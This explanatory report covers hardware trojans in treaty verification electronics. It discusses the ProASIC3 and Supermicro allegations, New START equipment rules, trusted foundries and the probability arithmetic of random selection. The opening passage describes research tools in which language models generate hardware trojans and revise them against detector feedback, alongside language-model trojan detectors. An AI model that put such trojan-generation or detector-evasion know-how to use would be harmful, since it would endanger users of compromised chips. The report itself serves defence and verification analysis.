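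Both of these trojans took specialists to design, but language models may reduce the skill required. *LATENT* (2025) uses a language model to generate trojans for analog circuits and refines them through feedback. *TrojanGYM* (2026) lets the model revise its design code in response to a trojan detector's results, and *CITADEL* (2026) uses a public catalogue of known weaknesses to guide insertion. This automation mostly helps attackers with access to the design code, which a foundry does not normally receive.

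Defenders use the same technology. *TrojanLoC* applies language models to design code and was tested on more than 17,000 designs with four families of trojan. It scored 0.99 for recognising which blocks of code contained a trojan and 0.92 for finding the exact lines, where 1 would mean that it found everything and raised no false alarms. The test collection was created for the same project, however, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would detect a new type of trojan from a well-funded state.

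*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) suggests that success in detecting trojans in small circuits may not carry over to a modern processor. Most public test circuits are far smaller than commercial chips, so the researchers automatically generated trojan-like patterns in netlists with up to millions of connections. Leading detection programs that analyse a circuit as a network of connected points failed to find these patterns. This doesn't contradict the *TrojanLoC* results, because *TrojanLoC* is a different type of program and works on a different description of the chip.

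### Evidence from chips in use

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The closest cases are two well-known allegations, one from before 2014 and one from after.

In May 2012 an early draft of a paper by the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov and his co-author, Woods, became public by accident. They had found what they called a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits customers set up after manufacture) that the American company Microsemi sold for military and industrial uses. By analysing the chip's electrical emissions, they extracted a secret key that they said let them override the customer's protection and then read, reprogram or disable the chip.

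News reports took this to mean that a Chinese factory had sabotaged an American chip. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denied saying so. Microsemi replied that the key opened an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, that it disabled this facility in every chip it shipped, and that only the customer's own passcode could open it. SecurityWeek reported that critics wondered what sort of device the researchers had tested. The researchers answered that the key was the same across four families of chips, that the company did not tell customers they had to set a special fuse to protect it, and that their technique could also extract the customer's passcode. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, collected both replies.

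Skorobogatov later reported that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the feature was the factory test interface. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well the company had locked it, and there is no public evidence that anyone added it to harm customers. Another researcher, quoted by Schneier, thought it was a debugging feature, perhaps part of a block that the original designer had bought from another company. He considered it very unlikely that a factory could add something so complex, but thought a factory could re-enable a feature the designer had switched off, because this might require changing only one bit.

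A treaty partner would have good reason to reject the ProASIC3 for the detector, even though the chip is not a confirmed trojan. A host that had the key and could reach the chip's test connection could reprogram the detector, whatever the feature's original purpose. Mavroudis and colleagues deliberately define a secure system without distinguishing honest mistakes from trojans, since either can expose the same secrets.

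In the second allegation, Bloomberg Businessweek reported on 4 October 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny malicious chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. It cited 17 anonymous sources and said the attack had reached some 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon (*Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware*, 2018). The chips supposedly let spies contact the servers remotely and change their operating systems (Fortune, 2018).

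Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story. Supermicro said that it had never found such a chip and that no customer or government agency had ever told it of one. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, according to a later Fortune article (2018), and Britain's cyber security agency took a similar position. Apple told Congress that its tools continuously scanned for the kind of outgoing traffic such chips would produce and had found none, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). Bloomberg still stood by its story at the end of November.

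In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) found the story plausible but did not believe it. He argued that if somebody had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to compromise such equipment. The first argument is strong for an extra component on a board, which is easy to photograph, but would be much weaker for a doping change. Apple's evidence came from scanning network traffic, which cannot reveal a dormant trojan because a dormant trojan sends nothing. Scanning is also no help with a device like the detector, which has no network connection.

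The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that trojans are rare. Few people look for them, because taking a chip apart is expensive and destroys it, and a government that found one might keep quiet to mislead the attacker. But millions of people use the popular chips, so a frequently activated trojan would have had many chances to cause a visible fault. Large-scale sabotage of ordinary chips is therefore probably uncommon. Schneier's point that attackers have easier methods may explain why, since a spy who can change a server's software over the internet doesn't need to bribe a foundry.

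This explanation does not apply well to treaty equipment. Both parties will examine the detector's firmware, the detector has no internet connection, and guards and seals protect it. Because these protections block easier attacks, the chips become a more attractive target, and an adversary that wants to hide warheads may be a state with its own chip industry. The record of ordinary chips can't show how likely such an attack is, since very few of them have been worth that much effort.

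### When the designer may be the adversary

Most work on foundry attacks assumes that the design is sound. In the threat model of Yang and colleagues, the design firm and the layout contractor are honest, and the file that reaches the foundry is exactly what the customer ordered. Inspectors can then use the layout as a reference, comparing images of a chip with the file and treating any unexplained difference as suspicious.

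Comparing a chip with its layout fails if the designer is dishonest, because the layout already contains the trojan and the foundry's chip matches it. Becker and colleagues list licensed blocks, design software and untrustworthy employees among the possible sources of trojans at the design stage. Behnam adds that attackers tend to prefer this stage because they don't need access to a foundry. The same problem could arise without malice, as with the ProASIC3, where a test interface that belongs to the design would appear in both the layout and the chip.

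The step-by-step comparisons that Brotz proposes show only that nothing changed between the versions compared, so somebody still has to read and judge the original design code. Software can do some of these comparisons by equivalence checking, which proves mathematically that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically.

This last step has no trusted version to compare with, so researchers have written programs that search the code for circuits that seem to do nothing. Behnam describes FANCI, which flags signals that hardly ever influence the output, and VeriTrust, which flags inputs that make no difference during testing. A later project, DeTrust, spread a trojan's trigger over several steps so that neither program found it. Even a test campaign that runs every line of the code can miss a trojan, because it may never run the relevant lines under the condition that triggers it.

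A proof offers more certainty than a search. For example, the designer of the detector's processor could be required to prove that the green lamp lights only when the sum is below the limit. Behnam cautions that security aims are hard to turn into exact statements that a program can check. The lamp rule is easy to state, but it is much harder to state, let alone prove, that no information about the tallies leaves the chip by any route, including the current it draws.

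How thoroughly the two states can check a chip for trojans depends on what they buy. If they commission a simple chip, both can review the code, and the foundry is then the main remaining place where a trojan could be inserted. If they buy an off-the-shelf processor, they would have no code or layout to review, and comparing two copies would not reveal a trojan inserted by the designer.

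## Choosing who designs, supplies and manufactures the electronics

The two states in the detector example have to agree who will supply the ten copies before anyone orders parts. The party that designs, buys and assembles the detectors has little reason to distrust them, except that a factory or courier may have added something. The other party at first has only the supplier's assurance that the detectors contain nothing hidden.

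| Who supplies the detector | Who gains assurance easily | Who stays in doubt | What can restore confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring party | Monitoring party, which built the device to report the truth | Host, because the device might leak the spectrum | The host examines the device, surveys it for emissions and keeps it after a measurement |
| Host | Host, which built the device to keep its secrets | Monitoring party, because the lamp might be rigged | The monitoring party takes some copies apart, tests others with known sources and seals the rest |
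| Both, from a joint design | Neither fully, though both know what the device should contain | Each party, about the parts that the other bought or handled | Both compare finished copies with the design and guard them together |

The IAEA's cameras at Karaj belonged to the monitoring party. Vavrek and colleagues note that in states without nuclear weapons, inspectors often leave instruments in locked cabinets at power plants and fuel factories, and rely on tags, seals and video cameras to show that nobody has touched them. A host can usually accept this for reactor fuel, but a state that presents a warhead will probably want to supply its own detector. The monitoring party would then have to rely on an instrument made by the state it is checking.

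Joint development is an obvious compromise, and the United Kingdom and Norway built their information barrier that way. Both parties understand the resulting design, but they must still choose who supplies each part and who assembles the boards. Benz and Tolk (2018) treat these separate choices as an opportunity in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*. They propose identifying which modules matter most to each party, then arranging for one party to provide a module in a way that lets the other trust it. American working groups had been looking for such a solution since 1999, and Benz and Tolk observe that programmable parts make it harder to find.

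### Equipment under New START

Under New START, the United States and Russia split the supply of inspection equipment between the inspectors and the host, and the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* lists the items down to spare bulbs. Inspectors brought their own measuring tapes, pocket calculators, torches and seals. The host supplied the cameras, and its escort took the photographs while the inspectors checked that the prints were in focus. The host also supplied the satellite receivers used to confirm whether a missile silo was the one the inspectors had chosen. Cameras and receivers can record information about a base that is unrelated to the treaty, which is probably why the host did not have to admit foreign ones. Using the host's equipment put the inspectors at little disadvantage because they could check both instruments on the spot.

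For the receivers, the parties agreed on reference points within 20 kilometres of the place where the host examined equipment. The host picked one point and the inspectors picked another. Each receiver had to show the agreed position at both, to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which stayed with the host's escort until they reached the silo. This is a sound test of whether a receiver works, but it would not catch one that gave false readings only near one silo. If a seal was broken, the inspectors recorded it and continued the inspection.

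The inspectors supplied the neutron detectors unless both countries agreed, in the treaty's consultative commission, that the host could provide them. The host used the detectors to show that an object on a missile or bomber was non-nuclear, as it had declared. Its escort measured the background radiation twice, averaged the two counts, and added four times the square root of the average to set a limit. An object passed if its own average count was no higher than this limit, which was 140 for a background of 100. Both sides saw the counts and could check the arithmetic on a pocket calculator, so the detector needed no information barrier.

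When American inspectors supplied the detectors, Russia had to accept instruments from a particularly unwelcome source, the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia. The American set contained two neutron detectors custom-built by Sandia and two modified commercial counters. The annex therefore gave the host several chances to object. Before the first inspection using such equipment, the inspecting country had to hand over one example of each model, apart from the calibration source, for the host to buy or examine. The host then had 30 days to reply, and no detectors could enter the country until it agreed. Vavrek and colleagues summarise this as a delivery 30 days before an inspection, but the 30 days were the host's deadline for replying. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which oversaw the earlier START treaty, had adopted the requirement to hand over examples before New START.

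The inspectors could then bring one to three sets to each point of entry. The host had eight hours to examine them in the inspectors' presence, and could take them partly apart as long as it did no damage. It could also impound any item it believed could do something unconnected with the inspection, without having to prove that anyone had hidden a function in it. The inspectors could dispute this only by going to the commission.

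Between inspections, the sets stayed in a secure room on the host's territory. The annex divided control between the two countries, although Vavrek and colleagues describe the room as host-controlled. The inspecting country provided the tamper-proof containers and used its own locks and seals, and nobody could reach the equipment unless representatives of both countries were present. On their next visit, the inspectors checked the containers, chose one set and tested it with a calibration source. If somebody had tampered with all the containers, the inspectors could use a spare set they had brought.

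For the host, the examples were the better safeguard. The annex put no limits on how the host could examine them, so it could buy one and take it apart completely. But the inspecting country chose which examples to send. A dishonest inspecting country could have sent clean examples and put a trojan in the sets it brought later, which the host could examine for only eight hours and could not damage. That might be enough time to find an extra antenna, but hardly enough to find a change inside a chip. The host would have been safer if it had picked its examples at random from the sets that arrived for use.

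The main risk for the inspectors came while the equipment was in storage. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with a state's resources could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. They add that the inspectors' own tests confirmed little more than that the detectors responded to neutrons, and included almost no check for tampering with the counter's software.

These rules could not be applied unchanged to a device that measures warheads. Under New START, if one of the stored sets stopped working and nobody had tampered with the containers, the inspectors had to take the faulty items out of the country. This was harmless for a neutron counter, but a warhead detector with a hidden memory could store a warhead's spectrum and then fail, and the same rule would require the inspectors to take it home.

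The rules no longer bind anyone. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022, then suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped carrying out its verification measures, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) fact sheet. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that in September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one more year, but without verification. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The annex is now mainly useful as a precedent, since it records what both countries once thought tolerable.

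### Buying parts without the seller knowing their use

Whoever supplies the detector will buy at least some parts from ordinary companies. Tolk recommends blind buys, in which the seller doesn't know who the buyer is or what the product is for, for hardware and software wherever possible. This includes the compilers, the programs that translate the detector's source code into firmware. A rigged compiler could add a hidden function even if the source code is clean.

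Buying parts anonymously protects against an attacker who wants to alter only the parts that will go into treaty equipment. Suppose a distributor has 10,000 suitable processors. An attacker who knows which 20 are going to the detector's builder can swap those 20. An attacker who doesn't know would have to alter a large share of the stock to have a good chance of reaching a detector, and most of the altered chips would go to other customers, who might notice a fault. If the attacker altered 100 of the 10,000, each detector with one processor would have a 1 in 100 chance of containing an altered one.

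Buying anonymously doesn't help if every copy of the product has the same weakness. The test interface that Skorobogatov found in the ProASIC3 was in every chip of that type, so an anonymous buyer would have got it too. Anonymous buying also can't protect parts after the purchase, while they are in storage or on their way to the assembly company.

Tolk also suggests buying enough of the critical parts, such as processors and memory chips, to last for the entire inspection regime. This makes sense because a part is easiest to buy anonymously before anyone connects it with the treaty. Once the parties have agreed on a design, both governments know which processor to tamper with. New START required inspectors to give the manufacturer and model of replacement equipment, if they knew them. But somebody has to guard a large stock for decades, and an adversary who got into the store could tamper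 with the parts for all future detectors at once.

One reason to buy all the parts from a single production lot is that inspectors can then compare them with one reference. But a single lot probably also means a single set of masks, so a trojan in the masks would be in every part. Buying from several lots or factories would make this less likely, but the inspectors would have more kinds of chip to examine.

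Anonymous buyers may also find it harder to ask where a part came from. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), Brett Hamilton of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center said that some counterfeits are genuine chips that failed factory tests or were removed from old equipment, while others are copies from an unknown factory that behave like the original but may have an altered function. A buyer could reduce the risk of counterfeits by ordering anonymously from the manufacturer's own distributors rather than brokers.

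The greatest difficulty with blind buys in a treaty is that they reassure only the buyer. If the host says it bought the processors anonymously, the monitoring party cannot tell whether that is true or whether the host swapped them afterwards. The parties could get around this by having a joint team buy the parts and immediately place them under both countries' seals, though they would then be relying on the seals as much as on the anonymity.

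### Hardware from one party and firmware from the other

In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues at Sandia (2024) propose dividing a single device between the parties. They start from a design principle of the Trusted Radiation Identification System, an American warhead detector from more than twenty years earlier. Its electronics had a "red" side that handled the secret measurement and a "black" side that received only the harmless result and communicated with the user. In the new design, the host provides the red hardware, the inspecting party provides the red firmware, and each party brings its own black side.

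In the detector example, the host would build the circuits that hold the tallies, and the monitoring party would write the program that compares the tallies with the template. This would keep the monitoring party from hiding a transmitter or extra memory in the circuits, and the host from writing a program that always reports a pass. The monitoring party would also make the display, so the host couldn't rig the lamp that shows the result.

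The host could still tamper with the hardware, but this would be harder than tampering with a complete device. To raise the pass limit, for instance, a trojan would have to find where somebody else's program stores that number. The host will insist on reading the firmware before it lets the device near a warhead, and if it has not yet built the hardware, it can design a trojan to fit. Putting the hardware under both parties' seals before the firmware arrives prevents this.

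The host's best remaining opportunity to tamper is in the parts of the system that the firmware doesn't control. The red hardware gets its data from a detector through an amplifier and converter. If the host makes these, it could reproduce the trick that Vavrek and colleagues demonstrated, counting a tenth of the gamma rays twice, before the data reach any firmware. A circuit between the red and black sides could also replace a fail with a pass. The monitoring party would have to examine those connections closely and test the whole chain with radiation sources whose properties it knows.

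The monitoring party can also try to cheat. Its firmware has access to the secret tallies and could leak them through the choice or timing of the results it sends to the party's own black side. If the host's black side receives exactly the same signal, the host can at least look for anything unusual. The host can't tell from the signal alone whether a pass comes from the agreed test or a different one, so it has to read the source code and confirm that the program in the device matches it.

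The parties must also agree on a chip that can run the firmware. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, chose a field-programmable gate array, partly because an ordinary microprocessor has many unneeded functions that somebody could exploit. They also wanted to use the same hardware for different kinds of measurement, so that the parties would not have to authenticate and certify a new system each time. This would save considerable time, but a flaw that everybody missed would affect every instrument that used the design. The chip also comes from a manufacturer that neither party controls, and the ProASIC3 was also a field-programmable gate array.

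### Trusted foundries

The parties could avoid catalogue chips by having a chip made to their own design, but they would then have to choose a foundry, the factory that makes it. The United States has faced a similar problem with chips for its weapons. For two decades it has relied partly on trusted foundries, which the government has accredited for sensitive work.

Officials described the programme's history at the 2016 workshop. It grew out of a 2003 Pentagon strategy. In 2004 the Defense Department and the National Security Agency signed a contract with IBM that gave government agencies access to the company's chip factories. A Pentagon office, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, also began to accredit other suppliers, and a 2012 rule required weapons programmes to use accredited suppliers for critical custom chips. By 2016 just over 70 firms were accredited, together covering every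 stage of chip production. According to 2015 testimony, 22 of them could provide a full trusted foundry service.

Accreditation is a judgement about a firm and how it protects its work, and does not require anyone to take the finished chips apart. Ownership also matters. Late in 2014, IBM announced that it would sell its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company. The sale voided the security clearances of both IBM sites in the contract and broke the trusted supply chain, even though the factories had not moved. GlobalFoundries promised to continue the service until at least 2018, and Air Force official David Walker told the workshop that the government had no alternative to it. By 2016 GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary was on the accredited list.

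The programme never covered most of the chips in American weapons, because the rule applied to custom chips. Hamilton said that a very high percentage of the electronics were commercial products, many of them from abroad. An accredited foundry also can't protect a customer from a trojan that is already in the design. According to Brookings' *Compromised By Design*, the supply chain had almost no protection against that threat.

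The government also buys too few chips to compete with commercial customers for a factory's attention, according to Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon engineering official. A treaty that needs ten detectors, or even a few hundred, would have much less influence. Baldwin wanted a new model, with better ways to evaluate chips, that would let the Pentagon use commercial factories and still trust the results. Kerry Bernstein of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said, "For advanced lithographies, the trusted foundry era is over", referring to the manufacturing processes that print the finest circuits. Older processes were still available from accredited firms.

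An approach called zero trust, a term from computer network security, has since gained ground. *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a paper from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), defines it as "no implicit trust in any one component of a system". Buyers assume that an adversary is already somewhere in the supply chain, and collect evidence at each stage about where a chip came from, who had access to it and whether it still matches the design. Quantifiable assurance means using this evidence to measure the risk, which the buyer then weighs against the cost of further checks.

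The NDIA paper describes zero trust for hardware as unproven, with unknown costs and effectiveness, and warns that a poor version could create a false sense of security. It recommends using zero trust alongside accreditation, which was still in force in 2021. Two of the paper's principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had a commercial interest in keeping accreditation. Their doubts are still reasonable, because a factory makes a chip once and nobody can watch every step inside it, whereas a computer network can refuse a suspicious request thousands of times a day.

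Treaty partners have more reason than the Pentagon to prefer evidence. An American official may accept another American official's approval of a factory, but a Russian inspector would want measurements he could repeat. He could repeat them only if the foundry shared its production records with a foreign government and he could examine the finished chips with his own equipment.

### Why accreditation doesn't reassure a rival

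The main objection to using trusted foundries for treaty equipment is that accreditation by one government gives its rival no assurance. This objection rests on several claims that should be considered separately.

One claim is that governments accredit factories to keep foreign adversaries out. The IBM sale supports this, since the change to a foreign owner was enough to void the clearances. The accreditation programme was not designed to protect other countries from the United States.

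In treaty monitoring, each party's most likely attacker is the other party. If the United States were the host, the monitoring party would mainly fear an American trojan that made the detector show a green lamp when it should show a red one, and an American security clearance would do nothing to prevent that.

The objection also assumes that an accredited factory would help its government cheat. This is harder to establish, because the staff would risk a scandal and might refuse or reveal the request. But accreditation may make cooperation easier, because the factory already works closely with the government, its employees are used to secrecy, and officials could ask for a change without explaining its purpose.

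Together, these claims show that the host's accreditation gives the monitoring party no protection against the host. Accreditation could still help both parties by keeping out criminals, careless subcontractors and other countries' spies. It also reassures the government that granted it, though the device needs the confidence of both parties. In the Sandia design, the host could have the red hardware made at its own accredited foundry and feel fairly sure that the chip would not leak, but the monitoring party would still need other grounds for confidence in that chip.

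One of several proposals for giving both parties confidence in a single factory is to use a foundry in a third country. The rival government would then have no direct authority over the staff. A simple detector can use chips made with an older process, so the parties would not be limited to the few countries that make the most advanced ones. But each party would still worry about the other's influence there. An intelligence service can recruit an engineer in a neutral country, and an ally of one party may not be neutral. A factory's nationality can also be unclear. After the sale, the former IBM plants were in the United States but had a foreign owner. This made them ineligible for the Pentagon's existing clearance, although a Russian inspector would probably still have considered them American. A third-country foundry is most convincing when neither party has closer ties to it than the other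 and both can inspect the chips afterwards.

Joint oversight would put observers from both countries inside the factory. They could compare the masks with the agreed layout, watch the staff load them, and keep the wafers under both countries' seals until packaging. This would make it difficult to swap a mask or substitute a finished chip. Observers would be much less useful against a change in the manufacturing process, because they cannot see individual transistors and a machine that implants the wrong dose of an element looks the same from outside. They would also have to be present for the whole production run, and commercial foundries, which have trade secrets and other customers to protect, might not agree to this for such a small order. The parties could limit oversight to the masks, since a trojan in a mask would be copied into every chip made with it. In 2016 the Pentagon was planning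 to set up its own trusted mask supplier, so it evidently regarded masks as a weak point.

Manufacture could also be split between two factories, with one building the transistors and perhaps the lowest wiring, and the other adding the rest of the wiring. The first factory's staff wouldn't know how the transistors would connect, so they would find it hard to work out which ones to alter. This is a reasonable defence for a company that wants to hide its design from a foundry, but it fits a treaty badly because both parties need the complete layout to check the detector. Either government could pass the layout to a factory it controlled, whose staff would then know exactly what each transistor did. Split manufacture would mainly protect the parties against a foundry that acted alone or for another state.

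The host's foundry and the monitoring party's foundry could instead each make a complete chip. A device that used both chips and compared their answers properly would be compromised only if both chips were. The host would still need protection against leaks from the monitoring party's chip.

### Simple and old components

The parties can also make the choice of supplier matter less by using parts that are easier to check or that nobody had a reason to sabotage. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, argues for the second approach. His radiation detector uses a 6502, the processor in the Apple IIe, and stores secret information on punched cards. The chip's designers worked in the 1970s, when nobody expected it to measure warheads, so they are unlikely to have built in a backdoor for that purpose. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, far fewer than a modern processor,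 which leaves less to inspect. Its age does not protect it from later tampering, however. An original chip may have passed through many owners, and somebody could sell an altered modern copy as an original. The monitoring party would want to pick its own chips from a large and scattered supply, and the host would want to examine them, but the number of originals is limited and falls with every chip that an inspector takes apart. Glaser also proposes comparing warheads by a physical process, with no electronics in the critical parts of the measurement, so that no chip handles the secret. Kowitt and colleagues chose a middle course with their neutron counter, which has no processor. Its parts are still in production, so buyers can replace them easily, but a current manufacturer could learn what they are for.

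## Choosing at random which copies are used and which are taken apart

The monitoring party cannot open the detector that will measure the warhead, so it opens other copies chosen at random. The host presents several identical detectors, and the monitoring party picks one for the inspection and a few more to take home. What it finds in those samples is evidence about the detector used in the inspection. Tolk notes that the laboratory work often destroys the samples and that they never go back into service.

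Randomly chosen copies provide stronger evidence than the examples that inspecting countries chose and handed over under New START, because someone who rigs a copy before the draw can't know whether it will be used or taken apart.

### The six steps

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a complete procedure in 2012. If the parties have built ten detectors and the monitoring party takes three of them home, it looks like this:

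| Step | What the parties do | Whose confidence grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint development | They design the detector together, and each receives an identical "gold copy" | Both |
| 2. Certification | The host examines all ten copies to satisfy itself that none of them leaks | Host |
| 3. Random selection | The monitoring party picks one copy for the inspection and three to take home; the other six go into storage under both parties' seals | Monitoring party |
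| 4. Laboratory inspection | The monitoring party takes its three copies apart at home | Monitoring party |
| 5. Functional testing | The parties test the chosen copy together at the host's site | Monitoring party |
| 6. Use | The chosen copy measures the container | Neither; the earlier steps prepare for this one |

The host's certification remains valid after the monitoring party chooses a copy because the host has already certified all of them. The chosen copy stays on the host's site, and the monitoring party is never alone with it. The three copies that leave the country have never been near a warhead, so they hold no secrets, and the monitoring party already knows the design. Each party therefore gets the final private inspection it wanted, but of different copies.

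Tolk points out that the parties can't apply random selection to a system once it has measured a sensitive item. Norway and the United Kingdom designed their information barrier to relax this rule slightly. Before a measurement, the inspectors can have the host replace any module and then check the one removed. Even after a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processes the data. This exclusion limits the value of the later check, because that module is also the most likely place for a trojan that falsifies the result.

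Two years before the six-step proposal, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warned in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (2010) that people often view random selection as a "panacea". They stressed that picking a copy does not authenticate anything. It moves the inspection from the host's site, where time and access are short, to a laboratory where the monitoring party can take as long as it likes and could reverse engineer all the hardware and software. The laboratory must still be able to find a trojan, and the copies must stay identical after the draw.

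The 2012 proposal does not consider a state that is not committed to the treaty. The monitoring party has little reason to open copies unless it thinks the host might cheat, so it needs to know how well the procedure works against a host that cheats.

### Three opened out of ten

Suppose the host has rigged k of the ten detectors to light the green lamp whatever the container holds, and assume for now that the laboratory never misses a rigged copy it opens. The cheat works only if a rigged copy goes into service and all three copies sent to the laboratory are clean.

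The chance that the copy in service is rigged is k/10. Nine copies then remain, of which 10 − k are clean. If C(n, 3) stands for the number of ways to pick three items out of n, the chance that the laboratory receives only clean ones is C(10 − k, 3) divided by C(9, 3), which is 84. The cheat therefore succeeds with probability

P = (k/10) × C(10 − k, 3) / C(9, 3)

With two rigged copies, for example, this is 2/10 × 56/84, or 13.3%. The table also gives the chance that the laboratory finds a rigged copy, and the chance that a clean copy goes into service and the laboratory sees only clean ones.

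| Rigged copies | Cheat succeeds | Laboratory finds a rigged copy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The host's best choice is to rig two copies. Rigging a third makes it more likely that a rigged copy goes into service, but also that the laboratory finds one. If the host rigs eight or more, the three copies the laboratory opens are certain to include at least one of them.

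A host that cares about exposure would read the table differently, because it is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed with two rigged copies, and three times as likely with one. If a foreign laboratory found a rigged detector, the host would have difficulty explaining it away, and the discovery could end the treaty. Whether a one in eight chance of success is worth that risk depends on what the host hopes to hide.

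The result also depends on when the laboratory finishes. If the inspection goes ahead while the laboratory is still taking the three copies apart, a rigged copy may already have passed a fake warhead by the time the laboratory finds another rigged one. The monitoring party would then know not to trust the green lamp, but it might no longer have access to the container. The parties could avoid this by delaying the inspection until the laboratory reports, or by keeping the container under seal until then.

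Opening five copies instead of three would lower the host's best chance of getting a rigged copy into service undetected from 13.3% to 10%, but opening more than five would not lower it further. If the host rigs a single copy, that copy has a 1 in 10 chance of going into service, and if it does, the laboratory can open all nine of the others without finding anything. To lower the host's chance below 10%, the parties have to build more copies. With twenty copies and six opened, it is about 6.8%.

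### When the laboratory can miss a trojan

The host does well to rig only two copies because the laboratory in this example never makes a mistake. A real laboratory will miss some trojans. Suppose all ten detectors contain the same trojan, perhaps because it was in the processor's masks, and each inspection has a 50% chance of finding it. The probability that three inspections all miss it is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. With five inspections, it falls to 3.1%.

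A host that can choose how many copies to rig does better than this. If the laboratory finds a trojan half the time, the host's best choice is to rig five of the ten copies, which succeeds 22.6% of the time.

These figures assume that each inspection has an independent chance of missing a trojan, for example because of a poor photograph or an analyst's lapse. But a laboratory can also miss a trojan because its method can't detect that kind of change. If it photographs only a chip's wiring and the trojan is in the doping, it will miss the trojan in every copy, however many it inspects this way. The host would then do best to rig all ten copies, because the inspections would never catch it.

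The monitoring party will rarely know which of these situations it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that its method cannot detect the host's trojan, and that otherwise each inspection finds it half the time. If all ten copies are rigged, opening three leaves a 30% chance of missing the trojan. Opening nine still leaves just over 20%, because repeating a method that cannot detect the trojan does not help. The money for the six extra inspections would be better spent on examining the first three copies by a different method.

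Random selection defends well against substitution in some of the copies, such as by a courier who swaps one detector or a host that rebuilds two circuit boards, but not against a change common to all of them, such as one in the design or the masks. In that case the monitoring party has to find the trojan by comparing a copy with a design it trusts, and one copy is nearly as useful for that as ten.

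### Sampling a large lot of parts

The parties can also sample processors before they build anything. In the earlier example of anonymous buying, a distributor held 10,000 processors, and an attacker had altered 100 of them. If the parties draw n processors at random and open them, the chance that all of them are clean is C(9,900, n) / C(10,000, n). This chance first falls below 5% at n = 294, so opening that many gives a 95% chance of finding an altered processor, again provided that the laboratory recognises it.

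The size of the lot hardly affects this number. A lot of a million processors with 1% altered would need a sample of 299. The share of altered parts matters much more. If the attacker had altered only ten of the 10,000 processors, the parties would have to open nearly 2,600 to have the same chance of finding one. If the attacker had altered only one, they would have to open 9,500, and with a sample of 294 they would find it less than 3% of the time.

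A single altered processor does no harm unless it reaches a detector. If the parties pick the ten processors for their detectors at random from the lot, the chance that the altered one is among them is 1 in 1,000. An attacker with only one altered part can't steer it into the right device until the parties have picked the parts. Random selection followed by careful custody therefore protects the parties against an attacker who alters a few parts, while sampling protects them against one who alters a large share of the stock.

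Sampling parts is also expensive for a small treaty. The parties would open 294 processors to equip ten detectors, and would learn nothing about what happened to the ten chosen processors on the assembly line, so they would still have to open finished detectors. The rule is better suited to equipment that comes in large numbers, such as seals or the AI chips in a data centre.

### How the selection can go wrong

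This arithmetic depends on a fair draw, which is hard to arrange. In 1969 the United States held a lottery of birth dates to decide which young men to draft for the Vietnam War, and statisticians soon showed that the organisers had not mixed the dates properly. In a treaty draw, either party might also want to influence the result. If the host knows in advance which copy will go into service, it can rig that one and leave the other nine clean, and even inspecting all nine in the laboratory will not reveal the tampering.

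The host also has reason to want a fair draw, because it certified the ten copies by methods that left them working and could have missed something. If the monitoring party had supplied some of the parts and knew that copy 4 contained a transmitter, it could choose that copy for use unless the choice were random. The host could protect itself by opening a few copies that it draws at random and by insisting on a draw that neither side controls.

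One simple way is to number the copies from 0 to 9 and have each party seal a digit in an envelope. They open both envelopes together, add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. If the host wrote 7 and the monitoring party wrote 8, the sum is 15 and copy 5 goes into service. Every copy is equally likely to be chosen if at least one party picked its digit at random and neither saw the other's first. Eastlake (2023) describes a draw that outsiders can check, for choosing the members of a committee at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

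A fair draw is useless if copies are swapped afterwards. The host could replace the detector chosen for service with a rigged one, or replace a rigged copy on its way to the laboratory with a clean one. In the 2012 procedure, the host must keep custody of a copy from its certification until the inspection. The monitoring party must watch over the chosen copy from the draw until the inspection, and over its three samples until they arrive home. In 2010 MacArthur and colleagues pointed out that this is particularly difficult if the equipment is large and is in a host facility many miles from the border.

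In their 2009 exercise, the United Kingdom and Norway tested a cheap defence against swaps. The host supplied the adhesive seals for doors and containers, so the inspectors spread glue mixed with glitter on each seal shortly before use and photographed the pattern. They later compared photographs by flicking between them on a screen, which makes any difference stand out. To swap a seal undetected, the host would have had to reproduce the random pattern of glitter. The parties could mark the detectors' cases in the same way when they make the draw.

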